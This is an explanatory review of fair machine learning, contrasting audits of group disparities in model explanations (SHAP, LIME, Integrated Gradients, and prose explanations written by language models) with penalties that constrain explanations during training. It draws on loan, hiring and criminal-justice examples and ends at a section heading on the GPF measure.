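# Auditing explanations after training or constraining them during training: two approaches to fair machine learning

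## How models are explained, and where fairness can be enforced

Fair machine learning is a field of computer science concerned with predictive models that treat groups of people differently without good reason. Lenders, employers and courts use predictive models to approve loans, shortlist job applicants and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The models learn from records of past cases. A lender's record might hold an applicant's features (income, education, debts), the true outcome (whether the borrower repaid) and a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race by which a decision should not discriminate.

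Deleting the protected attribute from the records does little to make a model fair. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other features often allow a model to recover the attribute. A permitted feature that carries such information is called a proxy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of a widely used census dataset whose "relationship" column includes the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex.

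Most research on fair machine learning compares a model's decisions across groups. A smaller and newer literature compares the explanations of those decisions, because a model can approve men and women at the same rate and still base its decisions on different factors for each group. Some researchers measure these differences, called explanation disparities, in a diagnostic audit of the finished model. Others add a penalty for them to the loss that the model minimises during training.

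### Comparing outcomes

Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and its model approves 66 of the men and 38 of the women. The statistical parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive decisions, here 0.66 − 0.38 = 0.28. The standard complaint against this measure is that it doesn't depend on who would have repaid. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) contains several examples in which the rates match but the treatment of individuals is "blatantly unfair". Hardt and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which a lender approves the same share of each group but picks qualified applicants from one and unqualified applicants from the other.

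The equalized odds gap, from Hardt and colleagues, also uses the true outcome. Suppose 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women would repay. The model approves 54 of the 60 creditworthy men and 32 of the 40 creditworthy women, so the true positive rates are 0.9 and 0.8. It also approves 12 of the 40 men and 6 of the 60 women who would default, so the false positive rates are 0.3 and 0.1. The gap between men and women is therefore 0.1 in the true positive rate and 0.2 in the false positive rate. Papers combine them differently. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) adds the two gaps, which gives 0.3, while Wang and colleagues take half the sum, which gives 0.15.

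A model that predicted perfectly would approve 60 men and 40 women. Its equalized odds gap would be zero and its statistical parity gap 0.20. Whether the 0.20 gap is unjust depends on why repayment differs between the groups, which cannot be determined from either number.

Hardt and colleagues call measures of this kind oblivious because they depend only on the prediction, the group and the true outcome, not on the features or the form of the model. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, an auditor needs only a table of eight counts. This helps when a lender will not let the auditor inspect its model. However, two models with the same eight counts score the same on these measures, even if they work very differently inside.

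### Three explainers

To explain a model, researchers mostly use feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. The method that produces these numbers is called an explainer.

The simplest explainer is the plain gradient, the derivative of the model's score with respect to each feature at the applicant's values. It measures how fast the score would change if, say, income rose slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to image classifiers to find the pixels that mattered for a given label. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network.

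The plain gradient fails where a score levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the feature gets no credit, even though it alone raised the output.

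Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, measures contributions against a reference point x′ (papers call it the baseline). It moves in a straight line from the reference point to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-feature model, with the reference point at 0 and the input at 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives a contribution of 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the contributions of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually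 come within 5% of the correct total.

The choice of reference point matters. For images, a black picture is a natural way to represent the absence of input. A loan file has no equivalent, so researchers often use an average applicant and must decide which group to average over. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, work through a case in which the model treats income identically for everyone. An applicant earning 60,000 dollars, in a group that averages 50,000, gets an income contribution proportional to 10. Another earns 62,000 in a group that averages 55,000, and gets 7. The better-paid applicant seems to receive less credit for income, but only because the reference points differ. Measured from 50,000 in both cases, the contributions are 10 and 12. An auditor who overlooked this would report a disparity in explanations that was caused by the audit's reference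 points rather than by the model.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. SHAP starts with the average prediction, the best guess about an applicant when nothing is known about them. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. Each feature's effect depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The contributions again add up, this time to the difference between the applicant's score and the average prediction.

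Two explainers can give different attributions even when both sets sum to the change in the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Its output rises from 0 to 1 between the reference point (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the entire increase to the first feature, which is smaller along the whole path. Averaging over the orders in which the features can be changed gives each feature one half, because the output rises only once both have changed, and each changes last in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

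A more practical difference is that SHAP takes much more computation. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, reaching about a million with 20 features. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer Kernel SHAP, which approximates all the contributions together by weighted linear regression. Even approximations are slow. Wang and colleagues timed an audit of simple models on nine datasets, which took 84.71 seconds on average with SHAP and 0.25 seconds with Integrated Gradients. That is acceptable for an audit but too slow for a training run that recomputes its explanations at every step. Germino, Zhao and colleagues rule out standard SHAP during training for this reason in *Explanation Difference* (2025).

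### One score, two explanations

Germino and colleagues also give a good example of why explanations are useful. Two people with the same income, education and debts apply for a loan. They differ only in sex, and the bank approves both. The figures in the version below are invented. The bank approves any score above zero, the reference point scores zero, and the explanation assigns no contribution to sex itself.

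| Applicant | Income | Education | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Woman | +0.3 | +1.1 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

Outcome measures would be zero in a town made up of pairs like this one. Men and women would have equal approval rates and, if the members of each pair also repay or default alike, equal true and false positive rates. Switching the recorded sex and checking whether the score changes also reveals nothing.

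The attributions differ on every feature. The same salary raises the man's score three times as much as the woman's, and the same debts lower the woman's score 50% more than the man's. The absolute differences are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, which sum to 1.8. The sum would be 0 if the two had identical attributions.

The model can do harm even when both applicants get the loan. Germino and colleagues argue that it creates bad incentives by encouraging women who want credit to avoid debt and pile up education, even at the expense of income. The two scores also agree only at these particular values. If both incomes fell to a third, and income's contribution to each score fell in proportion, the man's score would drop to −0.1 and the bank would refuse him. The woman's would drop to 0.3 and she would still get the loan. If education were cut by the same proportion instead, the woman's score would fall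 to about −0.23 and the man's would stay above zero, so only she would be refused. In a population with enough of both cases, the refusals could balance, keeping the statistical parity gap near zero even though the model turned down men and women for different reasons.

In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard argue that a lender violates the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act if it judges men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history, even if it approves both at the same rate.

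The loan example lacks procedural fairness, which is equality between groups in how a model arrives at its decisions. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) trace the idea to the philosophy of John Rawls and to the social psychology research of John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who found in the 1970s that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they think the process was fair.

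Applying the idea to models takes some interpretation. In 2018, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people which features a model may fairly use, and scored the model by the share of people who approved of every feature it used. Wang and colleagues object that a list of inputs does not show how the model uses them, and that a model can take race as an input without applying a different logic to each group. Their own definition requires a model to apply a similar decision logic to similar people from different groups, with attributions representing that logic. Nearly all the work on explanation disparity assumes that attributions show a model's reasoning, though this is open to doubt.

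Explanations can differ between groups in quality as well as in content. An explainer might match the model's behavior closely for men but only roughly for women, which is a difference in fidelity. A woman who asked why a bank rejected her application would then get a less accurate explanation than a man would, even if the model weighed their features identically.

### Data, training and outputs

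A developer can try to reduce a disparity before, during or after training. Before training, they can change the data, such as by giving some records more weight or altering features to weaken their association with the protected attribute. During training, they can change the objective so that it penalizes disparity as well as errors. After training, they can adjust the model's outputs without changing the model.

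Hardt and colleagues worked out the last of these for equalized odds. Their procedure sets a separate approval threshold on the finished score for each group, sometimes with randomization, so that true and false positive rates match across groups with the smallest loss of accuracy. The lender doesn't have to retrain the model but must know each applicant's group when deciding.

Adjusting a model's outputs cannot fix explanation disparity. The bank applies its threshold after the model has computed the score, so wherever the bank sets it, income still adds 0.9 to the man's score and 0.3 to the woman's. Fixing the disparity requires changing the data or the training.

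Audits do not repair models by themselves. Popoola and Sheppard made this point in March 2026, when they introduced a training method that penalises explanations that shift with the comparison group. They wrote that analysing explanations after training can reveal procedural disparities, but that such analyses "do not prevent them from arising in the first place". This is true almost by definition, but it slightly understates the value of audits, which can lead to repairs. A bank that discovers the pattern in the loan example can shelve the model, drop a feature or train again. Wang and colleagues similarly use attributions to identify the features behind a disparity and then modify the model accordingly. The case for acting during training therefore needs evidence that a penalty achieves something that an audit followed by ordinary repairs does not, with a tolerable loss of accuracy.

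### A loss with penalties

Training a model means adjusting its parameters to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. Normally the loss measures prediction error alone, and the result is what we can call the unconstrained model. Most of the training methods that target explanations fit one pattern, which Popoola and Sheppard write out in full:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{out}}\,L_{\text{out}} + \lambda_{\text{exp}}\,L_{\text{exp}}$$

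Here L_pred is the prediction loss. L_out is the outcome penalty, which grows with a gap in outcomes, such as the equalized odds gap. L_exp is the explanation penalty, which grows with explanation disparity or a proxy for it. The weights λ_out and λ_exp set how much each penalty counts relative to the prediction loss, and setting both to zero gives the unconstrained model.

The weights matter as much as the formulas. Suppose one model has a prediction loss of 0.40 and the disparity of 1.8 from the loan example, while a second has a loss of 0.45 and a disparity of 0.4. Neither has an outcome gap. With λ_exp at 0.1, the totals are 0.58 and 0.49, so training favours the second model. With λ_exp at 0.01, they are 0.418 and 0.454, so it favours the first. No theory determines the right weight. Developers try several and pick one, so a paper's finding that fairness barely reduced accuracy may depend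 on the weight chosen.

Training by gradient descent also requires each term in the loss to change smoothly as the parameters change. A count of approvals jumps from one whole number to the next, so researchers use predicted probabilities instead. Integrated Gradients suits this purpose better than SHAP because it is already made of derivatives, but the computer must recalculate it for every batch of records.

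### The recurring datasets

Studies in this literature often use the same four public datasets. The last column gives Wang and colleagues' calculation of the statistical parity gap in each dataset's recorded outcomes, before any model is trained.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Protected attribute | Gap in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person earns over 50,000 dollars a year | 48,842 | Sex | 0.195 |
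| German Credit | Whether a bank customer is a good credit risk | 1,000 | Sex | 0.075 |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend | 6,172 | Race | 0.132 |
| Bank Marketing | Whether a client will take up a deposit account | 45,211 | Marital status | 0.048 |

These datasets are less standard than they look. In COMPAS, a positive prediction is unfavorable to the person, unlike a loan approval. In Bank Marketing, Wang and colleagues treat married clients as the disadvantaged group, while Germino and colleagues treat them as the privileged one. German Credit is so small that a test set made from a fifth of the data contains only 200 people.

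Researchers also prepare the same dataset differently. Adult has 14 features in Wang and colleagues' version, 32 in Popoola and Sheppard's and 94 in Germino and colleagues', largely because some researchers split a category such as occupation into a separate column for each value. A disparity summed over 94 columns is not comparable with one summed over 14, even when both papers use Adult.

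## Auditing explanations after training: what studies have found

In 2022, two teams separately tested whether popular explainers produce equally good explanations for different groups. Fewer audits have examined the content of explanations, but Yang and Howe (2024), in *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?*, showed that average attributions can differ between groups even when a model's outcomes are fair. Later researchers looked for the causes of the disparities and, in 2025 and 2026, turned to text, including explanations that language models write.

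### Fidelity gaps

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity by treating each explanation as a small model of its own. LIME, one of the explainers they tested, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant, collects the model's predictions for the copies and fits a linear formula to those predictions. The formula's weights are the explanation. The formula also yields a decision for the applicant, and a group's fidelity is the share of its members for whom this decision agrees with the model's.

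Write F for the fidelity across everyone, F_j for the fidelity in group j and G for the number of groups. Balagopalan and colleagues defined two fidelity gaps:

$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j) \qquad\qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{j<k}|F_j - F_k|$$

The maximum fidelity gap from average, Δ, is how far fidelity for the worst-served group falls below overall fidelity. The mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups, Δ^group, is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups. Suppose LIME agrees with a model for 95% of 800 men and 80% of 200 women. Overall fidelity is 92%, but fidelity for women is 12 points below that (Δ) and 15 points below fidelity for men (Δ^group).

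The researchers used four datasets. One was Adult, and the others were used to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam, whether intensive-care patients would die, and whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset, then explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two "global" explainers, which approximate the whole model at once. One global explainer is an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature, and the other is a small decision tree. The table shows the gaps for the neural networks in percentage points, with the gap from average before the slash and the gap between groups after it.

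| Dataset | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Law students (race) | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Intensive care (sex) | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Defendants (race) | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

Most of these gaps were small. The large ones occurred among the law students, whom the researchers divided into five racial groups, and with LIME on the Adult dataset. With logistic regression, which is easier to imitate, no gap exceeded 4.5 points.

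LIME's explanations on Adult were less accurate for men than for women, so the group with the worse explanations is not always the one an auditor would expect. With two groups, the worse-served group's gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the records. For LIME on Adult, the gap from the average is 6.9, a third of the 20.6 gap between the groups. Women make up a third of the records, so they are the better-served group.

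SHAP had gaps of zero, but this is weak evidence of quality because SHAP's contributions add up to the model's score by construction, so the two decisions always agree. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to a subset of the features, as people often do to keep explanations short, it had gaps too.

They also proved that a fidelity gap can distort an audit of outcomes. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while a decision tree that imitates it approves 60% and 45%. The model's statistical parity gap is 0.20, but an auditor who inspects only the tree will report 0.15. The theorem shows that this discrepancy equals the difference between the groups in the explainer's average error. Errors that cancel out within each group don't affect the discrepancy, however many there are.

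To estimate the effect on decisions, the researchers simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation of it. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between men and women in how often the officer decided correctly. The researchers estimated over 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year. This figure is only illustrative, because they took the officer's susceptibility to explanations from experiments on a different task.

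Balagopalan and colleagues then tried to repair the explainers without changing the models. For LIME they used Just Train Twice, which fits the linear formula, gives more weight to the cases it gets wrong and fits it again. For neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets, though gaps of one to two points remained, and it made no difference on the data about defendants. For the decision tree they duplicated records from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. That did little on most datasets and substantially widened the gap for logistic regression on the intensive-care data. Neither method reliably narrowed the gaps, though overall fidelity did not noticeably change.

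### Stability, consistency and sparsity

Explanations can also be less accurate for one group than for another. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, imagine a doctor using a model that relies on irrelevant details such as the name of the hospital. The explanation reveals this for male patients, so the doctor ignores the model, but for female patients it wrongly points to fever and heart rate, so the doctor trusts a bad diagnosis.

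Researchers in one 2022 audit compared explanation quality between groups on German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset of Portuguese school students. As in the other 2022 audit, the models were logistic regressions and small neural networks. The six explainers were LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and MAPLE (another method that fits a simple local model). They measured fidelity in two ways, along with three other properties.

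| Property | How they measured it | Significant disparities |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, against known weights | Overlap between the explanation's top five features and those of the logistic regression | 2 of 18 |
| Fidelity, by prediction gap | Change in the prediction after adding noise to all features outside the explanation's top five | 11 of 36 |
| Stability | Change in the attributions after adding slight noise to all features | 5 of 36 |
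| Consistency | Change in the attributions when the explainer runs again on the same input | 1 of 36 |
| Sparsity | Number of features with an attribution above 0.01 | 11 of 36 |

Of the 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant disparity. The share was highest for Integrated Gradients (a third), followed by SHAP (30%), LIME (11%) and MAPLE (4%). This is nearly the reverse of the ranking that Balagopalan and colleagues' measure would give, since SHAP with all its features cannot have a gap on that measure. How well an explainer does in an audit therefore depends a good deal on which property the auditor picks. Dai and colleagues found the same within their own results. In half of the cases with any disparity, only one measure detected it.

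The count of 30 needs some caution because the researchers report no correction for running 162 tests, and a 5% threshold could produce up to about eight significant results by chance alone. Each test also compared only five averages per group, one for each of five random splits of the data. The smallest p-value possible with so few averages is 0.008, so no single result could have survived a strict correction for 162 tests. The overall pattern is more than chance would produce, but the individual findings are uncertain.

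Some of the disparities may also be harmless. Dai and colleagues point out that a model may use more features for one group than for another, and hiding this difference would make the explanations less accurate. They are more worried about stability. If slightly different records from one group produce very different explanations, at least some of those explanations must be wrong. Other researchers have since made stability a goal of training.

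Three years later, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to text. The researchers tested six explainers on five older, smaller language models (four based on BERT, plus GPT-2), using seven measures of fidelity, robustness and complexity. Two of their datasets consist of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". All six explainers showed significant gender disparities on some measures. The disparities persisted when the researchers trained a model only on balanced pairs, and they concluded that the explainers were mainly responsible. In their cleanest test, however, the model had the unusual task of identifying the gender of the sentence, which a lender's model does not do.

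### Causes in the data

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, took the opposite approach from Dhaini and colleagues by using LIME throughout and varying the data. They generated 20,000 artificial records, each with a group, two features and an outcome. They introduced one defect at a time, then measured the fidelity gap between the groups.

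Having fewer records from the disadvantaged group had little effect on the gap. When the group's share of the training data fell from 50% to 5%, the gap for a neural network trained without the protected attribute stayed at 0.19 points. With the attribute included, the largest gap was about 1.6 points.

Covariate shift, in which the training data do not cover the full range of people the model is later used on, had a larger effect. For example, a lender's records might contain no women with low incomes. The researchers created this shift by removing all members of the disadvantaged group below some value of one feature. When the training records covered only 20% of the group's true range, a network that used the protected attribute had a gap of 4.46 points, compared with 0.18 points with full coverage.

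The largest gaps came from concept shift, in which the same feature predicts the outcome differently in each group. For example, an extra year of work experience might raise the chance of repayment a lot for men but hardly at all for women. As this difference grew from moderate to high, the gap rose from 3.70 to 27.63 points for a network trained without the protected attribute, but only from 1.47 to 5.92 points for one that was given each person's group.

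Logistic regression's fidelity gap never exceeded 0.6 points in this test because the model could not represent the difference between the groups, which made it simple for LIME's linear formula to copy. The model's accuracy still became less equal between the groups as the shift grew. A small fidelity gap can thus mean that an explainer is accurately describing a poor model.

Finally, the researchers left out a feature that affects the outcome directly. In the most severe case, this raised the network's gap from 0.09 to 1.55 points.

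These simulations match results on real data only in part. On Adult, Mhasawade and colleagues found that including sex widened the network's gap slightly, from 6.7 to 7.8 points, whereas it had narrowed the gap sharply in the simulated concept shift. Leaving out nationality narrowed the gap on Adult, though leaving out a relevant feature had widened it in the simulation. Adult has many features and probably several of these defects at once, and nobody knows the true relationships behind it. The simulations show that data defects can produce explanation disparities, but an auditor cannot use them to identify which defect a given dataset has.

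The choice of remedy still depends on the cause. If the training data lack low-income women, the obvious remedy is to collect records on them. Refitting the explainer or adding an explanation penalty would not supply the missing information. If the groups differ in how a feature predicts the outcome, deleting the protected attribute may make the explanations worse. An explanation penalty that forces the feature to contribute equally for everyone would then make the model fit a real pattern less closely and reduce its accuracy. That loss may be justified, but the developer should know what the penalty achieves in return.

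Balagopalan and colleagues offer some evidence on a third option, retraining the model to reduce differences in outcomes between groups. They retrained two of their neural networks against an adversary, a second network trained to predict a person's group from the model's predictions. For the law students, this cut the statistical parity gap from 14 to 9 points and the decision tree's fidelity gap between groups from 7.4 to 0.8, although the training did not target explanations. But when they reduced the parity gap to about 1 point, the model predicted that over 99% of students would pass. Such a model is of little use, even though it is easy to explain equally well for every group.

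They also tried removing information about the protected attribute from the data. On the intensive-care records, they kept only ten features that carried almost no information about sex. The fidelity gaps for the two global explainers fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, and the models still predicted deaths moderately well. The same procedure failed on the law student data because the remaining features were so uninformative that each model predicted one outcome for all students.

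### Bias in the system and bias in society

Explanation audits can also reveal that a model relies on a proxy. In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the right response depends on whether the system misrepresents people or accurately reflects an unjust society. They take this distinction from Paola Lopez, who calls the first case socio-technical bias and the second societal bias.

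One example of socio-technical bias is a hypothetical hiring system that rejects an applicant partly because she attended an all-female college. The system learned from the CVs of a mostly male workforce to treat being male as a qualification. The company can fix this, for instance by adding synthetic CVs from women to the training data. The applicant can also use an explanation that reveals this bias in court. Under EU law, evidence that gender influenced the decision may be enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which the company then has to rebut.

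Fahimi and colleagues illustrate societal bias with a bank that refuses a loan partly because the applicant has no real estate loan. Men have historically owned more property than women, so this feature is a proxy for sex. It is also lawful to use and predicts repayment fairly well. Fahimi and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the model can fix the underlying inequality, which calls for political action on who owns property. An applicant who did not know the history of property ownership would not recognise the proxy from the explanation alone.

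Austria's public employment service designed an algorithm to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work, and planned to concentrate its support on people with medium chances. The algorithm gave lower scores to women, people with care duties and non-EU citizens. These scores may have been accurate, but using them to withhold help would deepen the inequality they reflected. Lopez suggests using such scores to make the inequality visible instead.

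Fahimi and colleagues admit that the two kinds of bias are hard to separate. One could equally say that the hiring system accurately reflects a labour market that favours men. The classification depends on what one thinks the data should represent, which an attribution method can't determine. The distinction is still useful for anyone considering an explanation penalty. In the hiring case, a penalty would remove an error, but in the credit case it would make the model ignore something that predicts repayment. Doing that is a policy decision about who should bear the burden of past discrimination.

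### Explanations that language models write

Audits so far have examined explanations in the form of lists of numbers, which few rejected applicants could understand. Organisations can now ask a language model to explain a decision in prose, which creates new ways to treat groups differently.

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) tested five language models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B. Veldanda wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments, each of which stated a decision and asked the model to justify it. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's apparent gender, race, age or religion, or a combination of these, giving up to 400 pairs of explanations across the five models. Veldanda compared each pair on eight measures: length, number of distinct reasons, sentiment,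 hedging, reading level, vocabulary variety, use of technical terms, and how much the explanation changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision.

All eight measures showed highly significant differences, but the size of the differences varied greatly between models. The two versions differed in length by an average of 74.0 words for Qwen3 and 12.6 for Llama. Qwen3 sometimes gave one person several paragraphs and the other fewer than ten words.

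It is less clear that these differences are related to demographic groups. Veldanda tested whether the absolute difference within each pair was above zero, but any variation in wording will put it above zero, because an absolute difference can't be negative. Two ordinary men's names might produce differences just as large, and he describes no such comparison. The signed differences, which show whether one group consistently does worse, are mostly small. The absolute difference in sentiment scores, which range from −1 to 1, averaged 0.364, but no group's average score was more than 0.04 away from its counterpart's. But women got explanations 17.3 words longer than men's, and Muslims got 14.2 fewer words and 1.55 fewer reasons than Christians, although the religious comparison rests on only eight scenarios.

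Veldanda then tested two prompts as remedies on Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, the models with the largest disparities. One told the model to ignore personal characteristics, and the other asked for equally detailed and respectful explanations. Both reduced the disparity in how much explanations changed with the decision, by 78% to 95%. Neither significantly reduced the disparities in length, sentiment, hedging, reading level or vocabulary. For GPT-OSS, the disparity in the number of reasons also fell, from 4.2 to about 3.2.

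The 78% to 95% reduction may overstate the prompts' benefit, because the disparity would also disappear if a model responded by giving everyone the same vague explanation. Veldanda acknowledges this and calls for people to judge the explanations before anyone draws conclusions. He also suspects that the stylistic differences originate in training and would have to be fixed there. Two prompts failed on two models, which is consistent with his suspicion but doesn't establish it.

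*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) is a newer audit with a design better suited to finding causes. The researchers trained conventional models without protected attributes on German Credit and on datasets about Saudi employees, Portuguese students and US law students. From each dataset they took 100 people who had received an unfavourable prediction. Five language models then translated each person's SHAP explanation into prose, so the researchers could check the text against the numbers. The language models did this under three conditions: with the person's true protected attributes in the prompt, with the attributes withheld, and with one attribute swapped, such as a woman's profile labelled as a man's. If swapping the label changes the text, the label caused the change, whereas any disparity that remains when the attributes are withheld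 must come from the rest of the profile.

Factual errors came mainly from the profile. Among the Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reported the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated more experience as better. The model made this mistake for both men and women, but women were twice as likely to have that much experience, so it got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, against 70% of men. The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, made few such errors and showed no significant disparities in accuracy.

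Differences in content and tone came mainly from the demographic label, and they appeared even in the expensive models. When told an applicant's race, Claude often added that race had played no role in the decision. It did so for 38% of non-white law applicants and 12% of white ones, and relabelling the non-white applicants as white cut the rate to 10%. Explanations were limited to 250 words, so the disclaimer left less room for other content. Those for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features when the prompt included race and 28.0% when it did not. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than about girls in the school data, but not when the researchers withheld the students' sex.

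A more accurate model removes most of the factual disparities, and withholding protected attributes removes most of those in content and tone. But withholding them can also lead a weak model to make more errors. GPT-4o mini replaced an employee's true details with invented ones in 20 of 38 cases when it did not know the protected attributes, and in 6 when it did. Only the two expensive models with the attributes withheld showed no significant disparity between groups. With 100 people per dataset and a single prompt template, the study could have missed smaller disparities. Still, none of these fixes required retraining, which is a point in favour of auditing first.

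### What auditing and training require

Auditing explanations requires the group labels, features and model outputs for a sample of people. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, the auditor must also be able to query the model, because these methods record its outputs on altered records, but does not need to see inside it. Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient require the model's weights, or a developer willing to compute the attributions. Wang and colleagues' GPF measure, which compares the attributions of similar people from different groups, also works on a sample. Veldanda and Van den Bulck and colleagues audited commercial language models as ordinary customers.

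The sample must include enough people from each group. Van den Bulck and colleagues could not meaningfully compare foreign workers with others in German Credit, because only 2 of their 100 applicants were not foreign workers. To trace a disparity to its cause, an auditor will usually need the training data too, because finding a gap in coverage requires comparing the people in the training records with the people the model is later applied to. If the company under audit selects the sample or computes the attributions, the auditor has to trust the company, which limits what the auditor can certify.

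A developer who adds an explanation penalty needs the training data and access to the model's weights, because training changes the weights. Most penalties also require a group label for each training record. A bank that buys its credit model from a vendor can therefore audit the model but can't add a penalty to it. However, a model trained with a penalty may not require an applicant's group once it is in use, unlike the method of Hardt and colleagues, which sets a separate threshold for each group.

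Group labels can be hard to obtain legally. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data, such as race, religion and health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. These conditions are easier for a developer training or auditing its own model to meet than for an outside auditor. Sex and age are not special categories under EU data protection law, so an audit by sex does not depend on this exception. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk class.

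## Penalising different explanations for similar people

Wang and colleagues have tried both approaches. In 2024 they released GPF, a measure of procedural fairness for trained models, along with two ways to repair a model that scores badly. In January 2025 they built a similar comparison into training. The two studies use the same kind of small neural network and several of the same datasets, so readers can compare the drawbacks of each approach.

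### The GPF measure

GPF stands for group procedural fairness. It tests whether similar people from different groups get similar explanations.

Suppose the groups are men and women. The auditor picks 50 men at random from the test data and finds the woman most similar to each, then picks 50 women at random and finds the man most similar to each. "Similar" means a short Euclidean distance between two records once all features are on the same scale. The auditor then computes SHAP attributions for both people in each of the 100 pairs. This gives a set of 100 attributions for men, E₁, and a set of 100 for women, E₂.

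Next, the auditor measures how far apart the two sets are, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(E_1,E_1) + \bar{k}(E_2,E_2) - 2\,\bar{k}(E_1,E_2)$$

Here k is a similarity score that equals 1 for two identical attributions and shrinks exponentially towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bar means an average over all pairs. If the average similarity is 0.8 among men, 0.8 among women and 0.5 between men and women, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If attributions are as similar between men and women as they are within each group, the result is 0.

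The discrepancy has no natural scale, so the auditor compares it with the values expected by chance. To do this, the auditor pools the 200 attributions, repeatedly splits them at random into two sets of 100, and recalculates the discrepancy each time. GPF is the share of these random splits with a discrepancy at least as large as the original, so it is the p-value of a permutation test. A score near 1 indicates similar explanations, and a model fails at 0.05 or below.

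Wang and colleagues checked the measure on models built to be fair or unfair. They trained the fair models only on features with little correlation with the protected attribute. In the unfair models, the protected attribute raised the score for one group and lowered it for the other. Across nine datasets, the measure never exceeded 0.012 for the unfair models. For the fair models, it was at least 0.943, except on German Credit, where it was 0.525.

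*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that GPF depends on the explainer. Wang and colleagues replaced SHAP with Integrated Gradients and with gradient times input, and the scores correlated almost perfectly, but they tested only logistic regressions. For a linear score, all three explainers assign each feature its weight times its value, minus a constant that is the same for everyone. The constant drops out of any comparison between groups, so the results could hardly differ. They can differ more for neural networks.

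### Why a p-value is an awkward score

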